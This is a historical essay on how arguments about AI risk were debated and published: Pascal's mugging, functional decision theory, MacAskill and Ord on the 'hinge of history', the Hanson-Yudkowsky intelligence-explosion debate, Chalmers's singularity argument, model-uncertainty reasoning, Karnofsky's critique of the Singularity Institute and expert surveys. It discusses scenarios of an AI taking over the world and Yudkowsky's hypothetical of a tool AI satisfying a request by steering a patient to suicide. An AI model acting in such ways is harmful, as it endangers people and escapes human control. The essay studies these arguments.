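The dialogue also omits the worry about AI and Hanson's penalty. Bostrom may have avoided the penalty by changing the stakes. Hanson's reasoning depends on how many people are in the mugger's power, whereas Bostrom's mugger promises all the happy days to Pascal. The mugger also mentions a great many orphans who would benefit, but the calculation doesn't include them.

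In the article's only footnote, Bostrom credited Yudkowsky with the name, gave the address of his post, and thanked Ord and Roache for comments. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a later philosophy paper also written as a dialogue, refers to "Bostrom's original" and credits Yudkowsky only with coining the term. It mistakenly says he did so on LessWrong, which didn't exist when he wrote the post in 2007.

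### Newcomb's problem

Yudkowsky's theory of rational choice took much longer to reach a journal. It starts from Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced to the literature in 1969. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, describe a player in front of two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if she expected the player to take only that one, and left it empty otherwise. On average, players who choose each option get:

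One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

Evidential decision theorists treat a choice as evidence about what is in the opaque box, so they go by these averages and take only that box. Causal decision theorists object that nothing the player does now can change what is in the box. If p is the probability that it is full, the opaque box alone is worth $1,000,000 × p and both boxes are worth $1,000,000 × p + $1,000, so taking both is better by $1,000 whatever p is. Yet people who reason this way usually leave with only $1,000, because the predictor expected them to take both boxes and left the opaque one empty.

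A medical example favours causal decision theory. Suppose a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. On the simplest version of evidential decision theory, a woman should give up smoking because smoking is evidence that she has the lesion, although giving it up won't make her healthier.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted a rule that would let people take one box and still smoke. They treat a decision as the output of a mathematical function. Two working calculators will both give 7,336 as the sum of 6,288 and 1,048, though neither affects the other. A good predictor has, in effect, worked out the same function as the player. The player should therefore ask what would happen if that function had a different output, which would change the prediction but not the lesion.

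They supported this distinction by imagining that a causal decision theorist could bind herself in advance. Before the predictor makes a prediction, the theorist would gladly commit to taking one box, since this would make the million more likely. But she would see no point in committing not to smoke.

### From five decision theorists to a journal

Yudkowsky had written up an earlier version, timeless decision theory, in a paper of more than a hundred pages. In the comments on *Philosophy*, Muehlhauser's attack on academic philosophy, a professional philosopher with the username djc said he had sent the paper to five of the world's leading decision theorists, and that those who replied "clearly hadn't grasped the main idea". Other users identified djc from his initials and interests as David Chalmers, a prominent philosopher of mind.

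He didn't say how many had replied, but he blamed the paper because he thought these people would have understood a clear statement of the idea. Another reader said his eyes hurt after twenty pages. In a separate comment, djc wrote that working in isolation "usually leads to mistakes and reinventions" but also produces new ideas.

Yudkowsky and Soares sent a philosophy journal a version of their account of functional decision theory that was about a third as long as the full one. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed it and published his report as *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). The paper had already gone through one round of revisions, and he recommended another, but the editors rejected it. Schwarz doesn't normally publish his reports, but he made an exception because Yudkowsky and Soares were well known outside academia and he wanted to explain why philosophers weren't taking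 up their theory.

Schwarz thought the theory was wrong, but he didn't count that against the paper, since published papers rarely convince him either. He agreed that the paper made a significant point. His main complaint was that Yudkowsky and Soares treated two questions as one: what would happen if the player took only the opaque box, and what would happen if the theory recommended doing so. If the box is in fact empty, a player who took only that box would get nothing, but if the theory had recommended taking only that box, the predictor would probably have filled it.

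He also asked how to answer the second question, which requires supposing that a mathematical function has an output that it doesn't have. In mathematics, anything follows from a falsehood. By that standard, supposing that the theory recommended taking both boxes would imply both that the opaque box is empty and that it contains a million dollars.

Schwarz's other complaints were about scholarship. Schwarz found no mention in the manuscript of the similar theories that Justin Fisher had proposed and that Gauthier had proposed in *Morals by Agreement*. The online version names David Gauthier only for a different work, in a one-sentence list of people with similar ideas. Schwarz also thought that some of the criticisms of causal and evidential decision theory misdescribed what defenders of those theories believe.

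He used his own example to test the claim that followers of functional decision theory do better. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If following the theory meant not having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist and be miserable. Under functional decision theory, he should therefore have children, while a causal decision theorist in his position would stay childless and be happier.

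Readers of Schwarz's blog then reviewed his report. One argued that some of his cases were impossible, because a perfect predictor would never blackmail someone who would refuse. Schwarz answered that he had assumed an extremely good but fallible predictor. Another reader told him about a 1991 article in the journal *Mind* by John Leslie, who argued that if you have a perfect clone and kill a bird with a stone, you ensure that the clone does the same. Leslie had applied the idea to Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz's report hadn't mentioned him.

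MacAskill (2019) presented the argument to the theory's supporters in *A critique of functional decision theory*, which he posted on LessWrong that September. Shulman had suggested that he write something quick about why many rationalists took the theory seriously and academic decision theorists didn't. In the post, MacAskill apologized for being "sloppier" than he would be in a philosophy paper.

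In MacAskill's main example, you must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor who makes one mistake in a trillion trillion put the bomb there because she expected you to take the right box. She is long dead, and you will never meet anyone again. According to MacAskill, a functional decision theorist has to take the left box, because if their decision function had that output, the predictor would almost certainly not have put a bomb there. He thought any plausible theory should tell people to take the best option when they know exactly what each option will bring.

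Abram Demski, a defender of such theories, replied that a plan should be judged by its prospects before anyone knows what is in the boxes. Someone who plans to go left even if she sees a bomb will die about once in a trillion trillion cases, while someone who plans to go right pays $100 almost every time, so going left is the better plan unless she values her life at more than 10^26 dollars. But the woman in MacAskill's story can see the bomb, and it is hard to understand why she should die for a plan that would have been good on average.

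Commenters also found weaknesses in MacAskill's post, *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He argued that under Demski's standard, a woman who used to think she preferred avocado should order an avocado sandwich even after discovering she prefers hummus. Demski answered, correctly, that the best plan in advance is for her to order whichever one she turns out to like.

Another commenter pointed out that MacAskill hadn't said what the predictor's simulation of you could see. If it saw no bomb, it would have gone left to save $100. If you then saw a bomb, you would know that the predictor had made her one mistake in a trillion trillion, and a supporter of the theory could safely go right. The example is a problem for the theory only if the simulation saw a bomb too.

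Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, got functional decision theory into *The Journal of Philosophy*, with a more limited case for it. Their best example involves Death, who has predicted where you will be tomorrow and will go there. If you meet him, you die. You can go to Aleppo, stay in Damascus, or pay to climb Mount Olympus, where people who die get to talk with the gods. The outcomes, in dollars, are:

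| Your choice | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Wherever Death is, at least one city is worth more than Olympus, so a causal decision theorist never climbs the mountain. She dies in a city and gets nothing. A functional decision theorist expects Death to be wherever she goes, so she values each city at 0 and Olympus at 500, and climbs.

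Evidential decision theorists would climb too, so Levinstein and Soares needed another case to separate evidential from functional decision theory. A blackmailer who never lies sends a homeowner a letter only if she either has no termites and will pay him $1,000, or has termites and won't pay. An evidential decision theorist pays, because paying is evidence that she has no termites. A functional decision theorist refuses because paying wouldn't get rid of any termites.

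In their preprint of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares admit that nobody has a full theory of how to reason from mathematical falsehoods, and they keep to cases where they think the answer is clear. They also accept that a functional decision theorist should take both boxes if the predictor bases the prediction only on eye colour. MacAskill had raised a similar case, in which the predictor knows that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. He thought accepting this result would take away much of the theory's appeal, since most ways of predicting people don't involve copying their reasoning.

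The preprint's abstract says that causal and evidential decision theory face "fatal counterexamples", but the published abstract omits "fatal". The weaker claim is easier to defend, since both theories still have plenty of supporters, but no public record shows whether a referee, an editor or the two philosophers cut the word.

Publication didn't end the dispute. In 2022 Schwarz was still citing the 2017 paper as a preprint. In June 2026 a blogger who thought the theory "definitely wrong" posted an essay against it, *Functional Decision Theory*, subtitled "Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong". The blogger recommended MacAskill's and Schwarz's critiques, both blog posts, as better. At one count the essay had 7 points on the Effective Altruism Forum and minus 13 on LessWrong, so the votes may reflect the audience more than the argument. A commenter on the LessWrong copy claimed, without giving figures,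 that a good share of the most accomplished philosophers working at AI companies and similar places accept some version of the theory.

### The most influential time in history

In September 2019 MacAskill also posted *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* on the Effective Altruism Forum. He was writing for longtermists, who judge actions mainly by their effects on the very distant future. He had the impression that many of them thought there was a more than 30% chance that they were living in the most influential century ever, the one in which an altruist's money could do the most good. If a later century would be more influential, altruists might do better to invest their money and leave it to people living then.

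MacAskill associated Bostrom and Yudkowsky with one reason for thinking that our century is special. On this view, AI will soon become far more intelligent than people, and whoever or whatever controls it will then decide the rest of history. He pointed out that this would make our time the most important of all, not just an important one.

MacAskill started from a very low prior that our century is the most influential. If civilization has a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years, it can expect at least a million centuries, and only one of them can be the most influential. That gives our century a chance of 1 in a million, or 1 in 100,000 if the most influential century has to fall in the first tenth of history. Hanson's reply to the mugger has the same basis, since both men doubted that any particular person or time would have such exceptional power.

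MacAskill then asked how strong the evidence was. Moving from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 takes a likelihood ratio of more than 10,000, while a good clinical trial with a just-significant result has a ratio of about 3. The arguments about AI were informal, and few outsiders had examined them closely. People living through the Reformation or the world wars could easily have thought their own time was decisive. He ended with a probability between 0.1% and 1%, which he said felt "very made-up and very unstable".

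Ord replied in the comments that the prior did most of the work in this argument, and that he was quite sure it was the wrong one. If humanity dies out or locks in its values for good, later centuries can't be the turning point, so earlier ones should get more weight. He suggested Laplace's rule of succession. If an event hasn't happened in n periods, and its chance per period could equally well be anything from 0 to 1, the chance that it happens in the next period is

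1 / (n + 2)

Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries, which gives a chance of 1 in 2,002 for this century. Ord then argued that we should count lives rather than years. About a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, which raises the chance to about 5%. His preferred variant of the rule gives 2.5%.

The choice of prior determines how good the arguments about AI need to be:

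| Prior | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 10% |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (MacAskill) | about 11,000 |
| 1 in 2,002 (Ord, counting centuries) | about 220 |
| 2.5% (Ord, counting lives, preferred rule) | about 4.3 |
| 5% (Ord, counting lives) | about 2.1 |

With a prior of 5%, evidence no stronger than MacAskill's clinical trial would bring the probability to about 14%.

MacAskill answered that the two priors were about different claims. Ord was estimating the chance of a decisive event, while MacAskill was asking who would be the most influential. For that question, Laplace's rule gives strange results. The first person would have to give herself a 50% chance of being the strongest person ever to live, even if she knew that billions would follow. In a world of only three people, their chances of being the most influential would add up to three quarters, although one of them certainly is.

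Ord replied that he would use the rule only where an early event makes later ones impossible. He also objected that MacAskill's prior implies almost no chance of human extinction in the next century. Ord's rule has an awkward implication too, since it gives only a 1 in 2,001 chance that humanity would have got through 2,000 centuries without a decisive event.

Neither convinced the other, but MacAskill wrote that he had expected to disagree with people about the arguments for AI risk and had learned that the bigger disagreement was about priors. In March 2020 he added a correction to the post, saying that he had misstated his prior and caused confusion. He had meant the 1 in n chance to apply only if civilization lasts for n centuries.

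The academic version came out as a working paper in September 2020 and then as a chapter in an Oxford University Press book in memory of the philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) asks instead whether we are among the million most influential people who will ever live. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the prior is 1 in a million trillion. With only a hundred trillion, it is 1 in 100 million, and raising that to 10% would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10 million.

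Forum users had improved the chapter. Parfit had called our time "the hinge of history" in 2011, and Pablo Stafforini pointed out that Parfit had made a similar claim in 1984. Gregory Lewis objected that altruists need to compare the present only with times they can pass money on to. MacAskill responded by discussing a narrower claim about the next thousand years, and credited Stafforini and Lewis in footnotes.

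MacAskill left his debate with Ord about priors out of the journal article, and a note on the original post refers readers to the comments for it. He also left out his final estimate, an omission one reader regretted in *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?*.

The editing introduced two new mistakes, or at least didn't catch them, and both are in the publisher's final proof. In one footnote, MacAskill defines a Bayes factor, another name for a likelihood ratio, as the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence divided by the probability that it is false given the evidence. That is the formula for the posterior odds. The text also refers to two graphs in the wrong order. Neither mistake affects the argument, since he uses likelihood ratios correctly everywhere else.

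### Speed, literature and mistakes

Pascal's mugging took 21 months to get from a blog to a journal, and MacAskill's argument took more than two years to get from the forum to a book. Yudkowsky's decision theory took about ten years. The journals weren't responsible for all of that delay. Publishing the long paper sooner wouldn't have helped if specialists couldn't find the main idea in it.

Academic training seems to have mattered more than format for finding earlier work. Schwarz knew about Fisher and Gauthier because he works on decision theory, and the reader who told him about Leslie evidently knew the literature too. MacAskill's forum post also had unusually good critics, including Ord, a fellow Oxford philosopher, so academic philosophy deserves as much credit as open comment. A post on a subject that few of its readers had studied would probably not have drawn such useful comments.

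Nobody can say whether blog comments or peer review caught more mistakes, because most referees' reports, unlike the comments, are private. Schwarz published his report, which he doesn't usually do. Any reports sent to Bostrom, or to Levinstein and Soares, are still private.

In two of the three cases, the academic version omits one of the best replies. Bostrom's dialogue doesn't include Hanson's penalty, and MacAskill's chapter doesn't include Ord's prior. The second omission is more serious for AI risk, because Ord and MacAskill, two founders of effective altruism who were both at Oxford, had started from priors that differed by a factor of up to 5,000 before either considered any evidence about AI.

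## How claims about AI risk were assessed from 2008 to 2016

Eleven years before Ord and MacAskill compared their priors, Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about what a prior for an intelligence explosion could be based on.

### Hanson against Yudkowsky

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on Overcoming Bias, mostly in November and December 2008, and Yudkowsky's institute later published the exchange as a free 730-page ebook. The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom (2013) summarized Yudkowsky's scenario on his blog. In it, people build an AI that is better than they are at building AIs, it builds a better one still, and within weeks or even hours there is an AI smart enough to take over the world.

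Yudkowsky relied on what psychologists call an inside view, judging a case by a detailed model of how it would work. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce human brains, and the brains it produced along the way did little to speed it up. People later invented writing and science, but they couldn't redesign their own brains. Yudkowsky argued that an AI could rewrite the part of itself that does the designing, so each improvement might make the next one easier.

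He compared this to a nuclear reactor, where the reaction dies away if each splitting atom sets off slightly less than one more on average, and grows exponentially if it sets off slightly more than one. On this model, decades of slow progress in AI are weak evidence against a sudden jump, because a reactor just below the threshold also shows no rapid growth.

Hanson took an outside view, judging the case by the record of similar ones. He pointed to two earlier occasions when growth had sped up enormously. In round figures, the human economy doubled every 250,000 years when people lived by foraging, every 1,000 years once they farmed, and every 15 years after the industrial revolution. Growth therefore became about 250 times faster the first time and 67 times faster the second. If a third change of similar size follows, perhaps because of AI or computer copies of human brains, the economy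 will double every

15 years / 250 ≈ 3 weeks

or every

15 years / 67 ≈ 12 weeks

Hanson expected improvements in AI to come in many small pieces from many firms, which would trade with and copy one another. He therefore thought no single project could outgrow the rest of the world, while Yudkowsky thought one might. Scott Alexander, who followed the debate as a new reader of the blog, later described Hanson's view in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) as gradual, like the agricultural and industrial revolutions. The future Hanson expected was hardly calm, and it was gradual mainly in comparison with the one Yudkowsky expected.

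Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about method. Hanson trusted general concepts that researchers had tried out on many cases, such as the ones economists use to study innovation, and was wary of concepts Yudkowsky had devised for AI. Yudkowsky thought the old cases could mislead, since no earlier invention had improved its inventor's mind.

Both arguments had a weak point. Hanson's record contains only two jumps, and someone who accepts it still has to decide whether AI would be another. Yudkowsky's model depends on how much an AI would gain from each round of redesign, which nobody had measured. If that gain were slightly too small, the improvements would taper off instead of producing an intelligence explosion.

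Hanson and Yudkowsky could answer each other within days on the blog, but they didn't have to state their premises. Near the end, Hanson called a post "What Core Argument?" and Yudkowsky called his next one "What I Think, If Not Why" (Hanson and Yudkowsky, table of contents). They debated again in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, and Hanson returned to the subject in 2014, according to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Between those dates, Yudkowsky wrote a long technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, in which he recast the question in economic terms, asking what return an AI would get from investing its intelligence in becoming more intelligent.

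### Chalmers numbers the premises

The philosopher David Chalmers did what Hanson had asked for. He had known about the idea since his student days, and began working on it when he was invited to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York, a conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran. He gave the paper as a lecture in Oxford in May 2010, and the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published it that year as *The Singularity*.

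Chalmers (2010) began with a passage that the statistician I. J. Good had published in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people at all such activities could design better machines, and would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Chalmers turned this into an argument with three premises:

1. Before long, there will be AI at the human level.
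2. Soon after that, there will be AI above the human level.
3. Soon after that, there will be superintelligence, meaning AI as far above us as we are above mice.

He added to every line the condition that no "defeater" gets in the way, such as a disaster, a loss of interest, or a deliberate decision to stop. By "before long" he meant roughly within centuries, and by "soon after" roughly within decades.

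Each premise has its own support, so a critic can dispute one without disputing the others. For the first, Chalmers argued that the brain is a machine that people could in principle copy, and that evolution produced intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to produce it too. For the second, he argued that people will probably reach human-level AI by a method they can keep improving, as they do with most technologies. The third premise needs the boldest assumption, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

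Whether a series of machines, each designing the next, leads to much greater intelligence depends on whether the gains shrink. Suppose each machine designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, on whatever scale we use. After 25 generations, the latest is nearly 11 times as intelligent as the first. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, no machine ever gets more than about 21% above the first. Yudkowsky and Hanson had spent weeks on a similar question without stating it clearly enough for a reader to find.

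The condition about defeaters makes the premises easier to defend but hides some of the uncertainty. Someone who is 90% sure of the argument and sees a 40% chance of a defeater should put the probability of superintelligence at only 54% (0.9 × 0.6). Chalmers put few numbers on the steps and said little about whether one project could get far ahead of all the others. Hanson could have accepted all three premises, since a change that takes decades and involves the whole economy would satisfy them. The conclusion concerns only intelligence. Chalmers discussed safety separately and suggested, for example, that people study the first such systems inside a simulated world.

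Many philosophers and scientists responded to Chalmers's argument, partly because the journal had asked them to. In *The singularity*, Chalmers (2012) replied to 26 contributions and kept his main claim, that superintelligence will arrive within centuries unless certain conditions prevent it. Yudkowsky's posts had rarely attracted this kind of criticism, and Chalmers's claim was more cautious than Yudkowsky's.

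### The chance that the argument is wrong

Someone who reads an argument like Chalmers's may find no mistake in it and still suspect there is one. Three researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute worked out what to do with that suspicion, though their subject was particle physics. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, considered reports that put the chance of some catastrophe at, say, one in a billion. Such a report gives the chance of catastrophe only on the assumption that its own reasoning is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound:

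P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A)

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it does. The chance that the argument is mistaken and a catastrophe happens is then 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the report's figure of one in a billion. If the catastrophe happened, the explanation would probably be a mistake in the argument rather than a one-in-a-billion event.

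A 1 in 1,000 chance that an argument contains a mistake isn't pessimistic, given the error rates in science and medicine. Ord and his colleagues cited an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if readers examined every paper as closely as those in top journals. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on it. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors. An argument can also fail because its theory or model is wrong. In 1954 American scientists expected a nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

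The case they examined most closely was the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. Before the collider at Brookhaven opened, physicists had put the risk from one kind of accident below two in a billion per year. They reasoned that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the stars. The argument took about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give about a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere. In 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that people could observe only a universe in which their own planet had survived, so the Earth's survival was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. They corrected the argument for this and got an even lower figure, less than one in a trillion.

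Ord and colleagues expected the objection that, by this reasoning, nobody should dare to drop a pencil in case it ended the world. They answered that not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. They also applied the formula to their own method and found that even if it has a 90% chance of being wrong, a reader should still raise a one-in-a-billion estimate to about one in 10 million. Independent arguments for a low estimate make it more reliable, because all of them would have to fail. The *Journal of Risk Research* published the paper in March 2010.

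Arguments about AI usually ran the other way, toward a high risk. The paper mentions in passing that doubt about an argument should lower very high estimates just as it raises very low ones. This table shows both effects, again assuming a 1% risk if the argument is unsound:

| Chance that the argument is sound | Total risk if it implies 1 in a billion | Total risk if it implies 90% |
|---|---|---|
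| 99.9% | 0.001% | 89.9% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 81.1% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 45.5% |
| 10% | 0.9% | 9.9% |

A little doubt about the reasoning greatly weakens an argument for safety but barely weakens an argument for danger. With more doubt, the estimates in both columns approach 1%, the probability a person would assign without any argument. This starting figure is arbitrary, and for AI it corresponds to the outside view that Hanson had asked for. A reader who thinks new technologies hardly ever threaten everyone might set it far below 1%.

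The last row is the troubling one because someone who considers an argument for doom 90% likely to be worthless still ends up with a risk of nearly 10%, and will probably feel he has been very cautious.

### Karnofsky and rough estimates

Holden Karnofsky objected to this. He ran the charity evaluator GiveWell and was neither a philosopher nor a LessWrong regular, but donors kept asking him about the Singularity Institute. GiveWell (June 2010) called the risks from AI enormous and thought it a shame that so many people laughed at the subject, but declined to recommend the institute.

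Karnofsky explained his general approach a year later, in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). His first example was that most people would choose a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars over one with three reviews averaging 5. A beer website gets the same result with a formula that in effect gives every beer ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66. The formula would give the first restaurant about 4.70 stars and the second 3.97.

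For charities there is no count of reviews, so he replaced it with a measure of how rough an estimate is. Assume that the true values of the available options follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that the errors in the estimate do too. Bayes' rule then gives an average of the prior and the estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance (the square of its standard deviation):

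adjusted value = (prior mean / prior variance + estimate / error variance) / (1 / prior variance + 1 / error variance)

Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone estimates that a project is worth 10. If the estimate's error has a standard deviation of 1, the adjusted value is 5. If the error has a standard deviation of 10, so that the project might easily be worth nothing, the adjusted value is about 0.1.

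He then turned to Pascal's mugging. Suppose the stranger claims that paying him is worth X, and the claim is so rough that its error is also X. The formula becomes

X / (X² + 1)

which is 0.5 when X is 1, about 0.1 when X is 10, and about 0.001 when X is 1,000. Bigger promises are worth less. A person who merely assumes that the mugger is 99.99% likely to be lying gets 0.0001 × X, which grows without limit. Karnofsky thought people who made this sort of allowance wrongly believed they were being conservative.

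Ord replied in the comments that he and his colleagues at Giving What We Can already adjusted estimates toward a prior, and linked to the paper on model uncertainty. Karnofsky answered that the paper used one of the methods he had just criticized, and quoted its reference to a 90% chance of being wrong. Ord said his method was consistent with Bayes' rule but that a normal distribution was the wrong prior for such cases.

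Karnofsky's result depends on assuming a bell curve, under which a value ten standard deviations above the average practically never occurs. The formula therefore attributes nearly any huge estimate to error. Under a distribution with a longer tail, huge values are rare but do occur, and some projects might be as valuable as estimated. The result also depends on the error growing as fast as the claim. If the error stayed at 1, the adjusted value would be X / 2, and a large enough claim would again justify paying the mugger.

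Another commenter, David Barry, showed how much the spread of the prior matters even in ordinary charity. He took an estimate that one kind of health programme saves a life for $100 and assumed this was among the best 5% of results. A typical charity of that kind would then need about $4,500 to save a life if costs vary by a factor of 10,000, but only about $260 if they vary by a factor of 10.

Karnofsky said he was more confident in his intuitions than in the formula. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, supplied the mathematics. Amodei wrote in the same discussion that the formula was better for showing why explicit estimates mislead than for producing new ones. He thought many of the extreme technologies people worried about were too far off and too poorly understood for a detailed model to help, and the existential risks he took seriously at the time were mainly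 asteroids and nuclear war. GiveWell later extended the point in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, arguing that an estimate with a less reliable basis should carry less weight even when someone has tried to adjust for uncertainty.

### "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute"

In May 2012 Karnofsky applied these standards to the institute in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He showed a draft to Muehlhauser, Beckstead, Amodei and several others, then posted it on LessWrong, where the institute's supporters would see it. He granted that reducing the risk of human extinction was a promising cause, but he thought the institute's argument for its own work was wrong, or at least too vague to refute.

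The Singularity Institute hoped to work out how to give a powerful AI goals that matched human values. Karnofsky imagined that it had succeeded as far as anyone could tell, and that 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the proof. He still put the chance of disaster above 90% if somebody then switched the machine on. He quoted Wei Dai's point that cryptographers still find mistakes in security proofs after decades of practice. "Complex plans usually fail when unaccompanied by feedback loops," Karnofsky added. This is the model-uncertainty argument, applied to the institute instead of the collider physicists.

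He also thought the institute had overlooked a safer design. Google Maps works out a route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it. A very intelligent AI could likewise be a tool that reports its calculations instead of an agent that acts on them. Finally, he thought the scenario required a sudden jump to general intelligence. Better specialized software might change the world first, in which case planning for such an AI in 2012 would be like designing Facebook before the internet.

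Karnofsky's most hurtful criticism was about how the institute's members decided what to believe. They taught rationality, but he saw no evidence that they were more rational than anyone else. He had read most of the Sequences and enjoyed them, but he compared them to good essays on basketball, which don't show that the author can play. He wanted to see achievements that outsiders would recognize, such as a commercial success or a prestigious award. He also suspected that when clever people rejected the institute's arguments, its supporters blamed those people's poor reasoning instead of improving the arguments.

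Recognized success is a rough test of judgement about AI, since a businesswoman can run a company very well and still be bad at judging what computers will do in 50 years. But Karnofsky had a good reason to want such a test. The institute's main claims would stay untested for decades, so its members needed some other way to find out whether they were fooling themselves.

Karnofsky's criticism that the institute's endorsements were lacking was also hard to dispute. In an earlier exchange, Tallinn and Karnofsky (2011), Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the institute, had quoted Moshe Looks, who led work on general AI at Google. Looks had told a conference in Oxford that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky, "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right". This was a real endorsement by a relevant expert, but it came from only one person.

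Karnofsky knew that he couldn't read every comment on LessWrong, so he promised to read up to 50,000 words that the institute officially approved as its answer. This was more like an editor asking for revisions than open comment, and it forced the institute to choose which arguments to endorse. Muehlhauser approved three texts totaling 13,940 words.

Muehlhauser mostly agreed about the organization. He had become director the previous November, and he listed what had changed, from bookkeeping to a plan for more peer-reviewed papers in 2012 than in all earlier years combined. He had also hired the philosopher Rachael Briggs to explain Yudkowsky's decision theory for a leading journal. Many of the fixes came straight from a beginner's guide to running charities. He wrote that the institute had "tested every method except the method of trying" and called this a failure of rationality, since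 most of the fixes had cost very little.

Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, argued that a tool would need most of the same safety work. Google Maps can show a driver the whole route, but a machine that designs a protein to cure cancer can't show a doctor why it will work, because no human can check how the molecule folds. Someone might instruct the machine to prefer plans that people understand and predictions that come true, but it could still cause harm. If a patient asked for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, the machine could tell him that he would certainly die soon. If he then killed himself, the plan would have been easy to understand, and the disease would be gone at no cost, as predicted.

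He also denied that tools were the normal form of software. Nobody approves each movement of data in a computer's memory, and trading programs buy and sell shares far too fast for anyone to approve. He answered the charge of neglect by listing well-known AI researchers who had each proposed a different obvious solution. None had proposed tools, so he didn't think it negligent to have left tools out.

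This is a fair answer about negligence but a weaker one about evidence, because Karnofsky had complained that nobody could find the institute's case in print, and Yudkowsky had to write much of it for the reply. Before the post went up, Muehlhauser had admitted to Karnofsky that his objections were either correct or ones the institute had never clearly answered.

In the comments on Muehlhauser's *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (2012), one reader said that an extraordinary claim required extraordinary evidence. Yudkowsky objected that people often confuse large consequences with low prior probability. Global warming has huge consequences, but it was never improbable, because ordinary physics predicts that carbon dioxide will trap heat. He was right about the distinction, but superintelligence is like global warming in this way only if ordinary computer science predicts it, and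 few computer scientists in 2012 thought so. Karnofsky replied that the broader the institute's mission, the more impressive its team needed to be.

### Asking the experts

In 2012 and 2013, Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller, then also at the Future of Humanity Institute, asked computer scientists what they expected from AI. They avoided the phrase "artificial intelligence" in their main definition because it would put some people off. They asked when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, how soon far better machines would follow, and whether the long-run effect on humanity would be good or bad (Müller and Bostrom 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*).

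They invited about 550 people from four groups, and 170 replied, or 31%:

| Group | Invited | Replied | Median year for a 50% chance of such machines | Mean chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 2048 | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 26 | 2050 | 6% |
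| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 2050 | 8% |
| All | 549 | 170 | 2040 | 18% |

Müller and Bostrom reported that the experts they surveyed saw a 31% chance of a bad result, including a 13% chance of one short of catastrophe. They concluded that this was reason enough to study the problem.

The 18% average depends heavily on who answered. Two thirds of the replies came from the first two groups, which were drawn from conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organized or hosted. Weighting each group by the number of people invited lowers the average to about 12%. Among the most-cited authors, the average was 8%. That is still a startling figure from people in an established profession, but 71 of those 100 authors didn't reply.

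Some of the people Müller and Bostrom surveyed thought the exercise was foolish. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI who had spoken at the first conference, wrote that the questionnaire "is biased and is a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who hadn't replied to explain their views, and got three more answers. None of the three suggested that sceptics had stayed away, but three answers are too few to rule that out.

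The results of earlier surveys depended heavily on the question and the audience. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, 41% of those voting thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought they never would. In 1973, Donald Michie reported a poll of 67 computer scientists in Britain and America. Of those who answered a question about machines taking over human affairs, about half called the risk negligible and most of the rest called it substantial.

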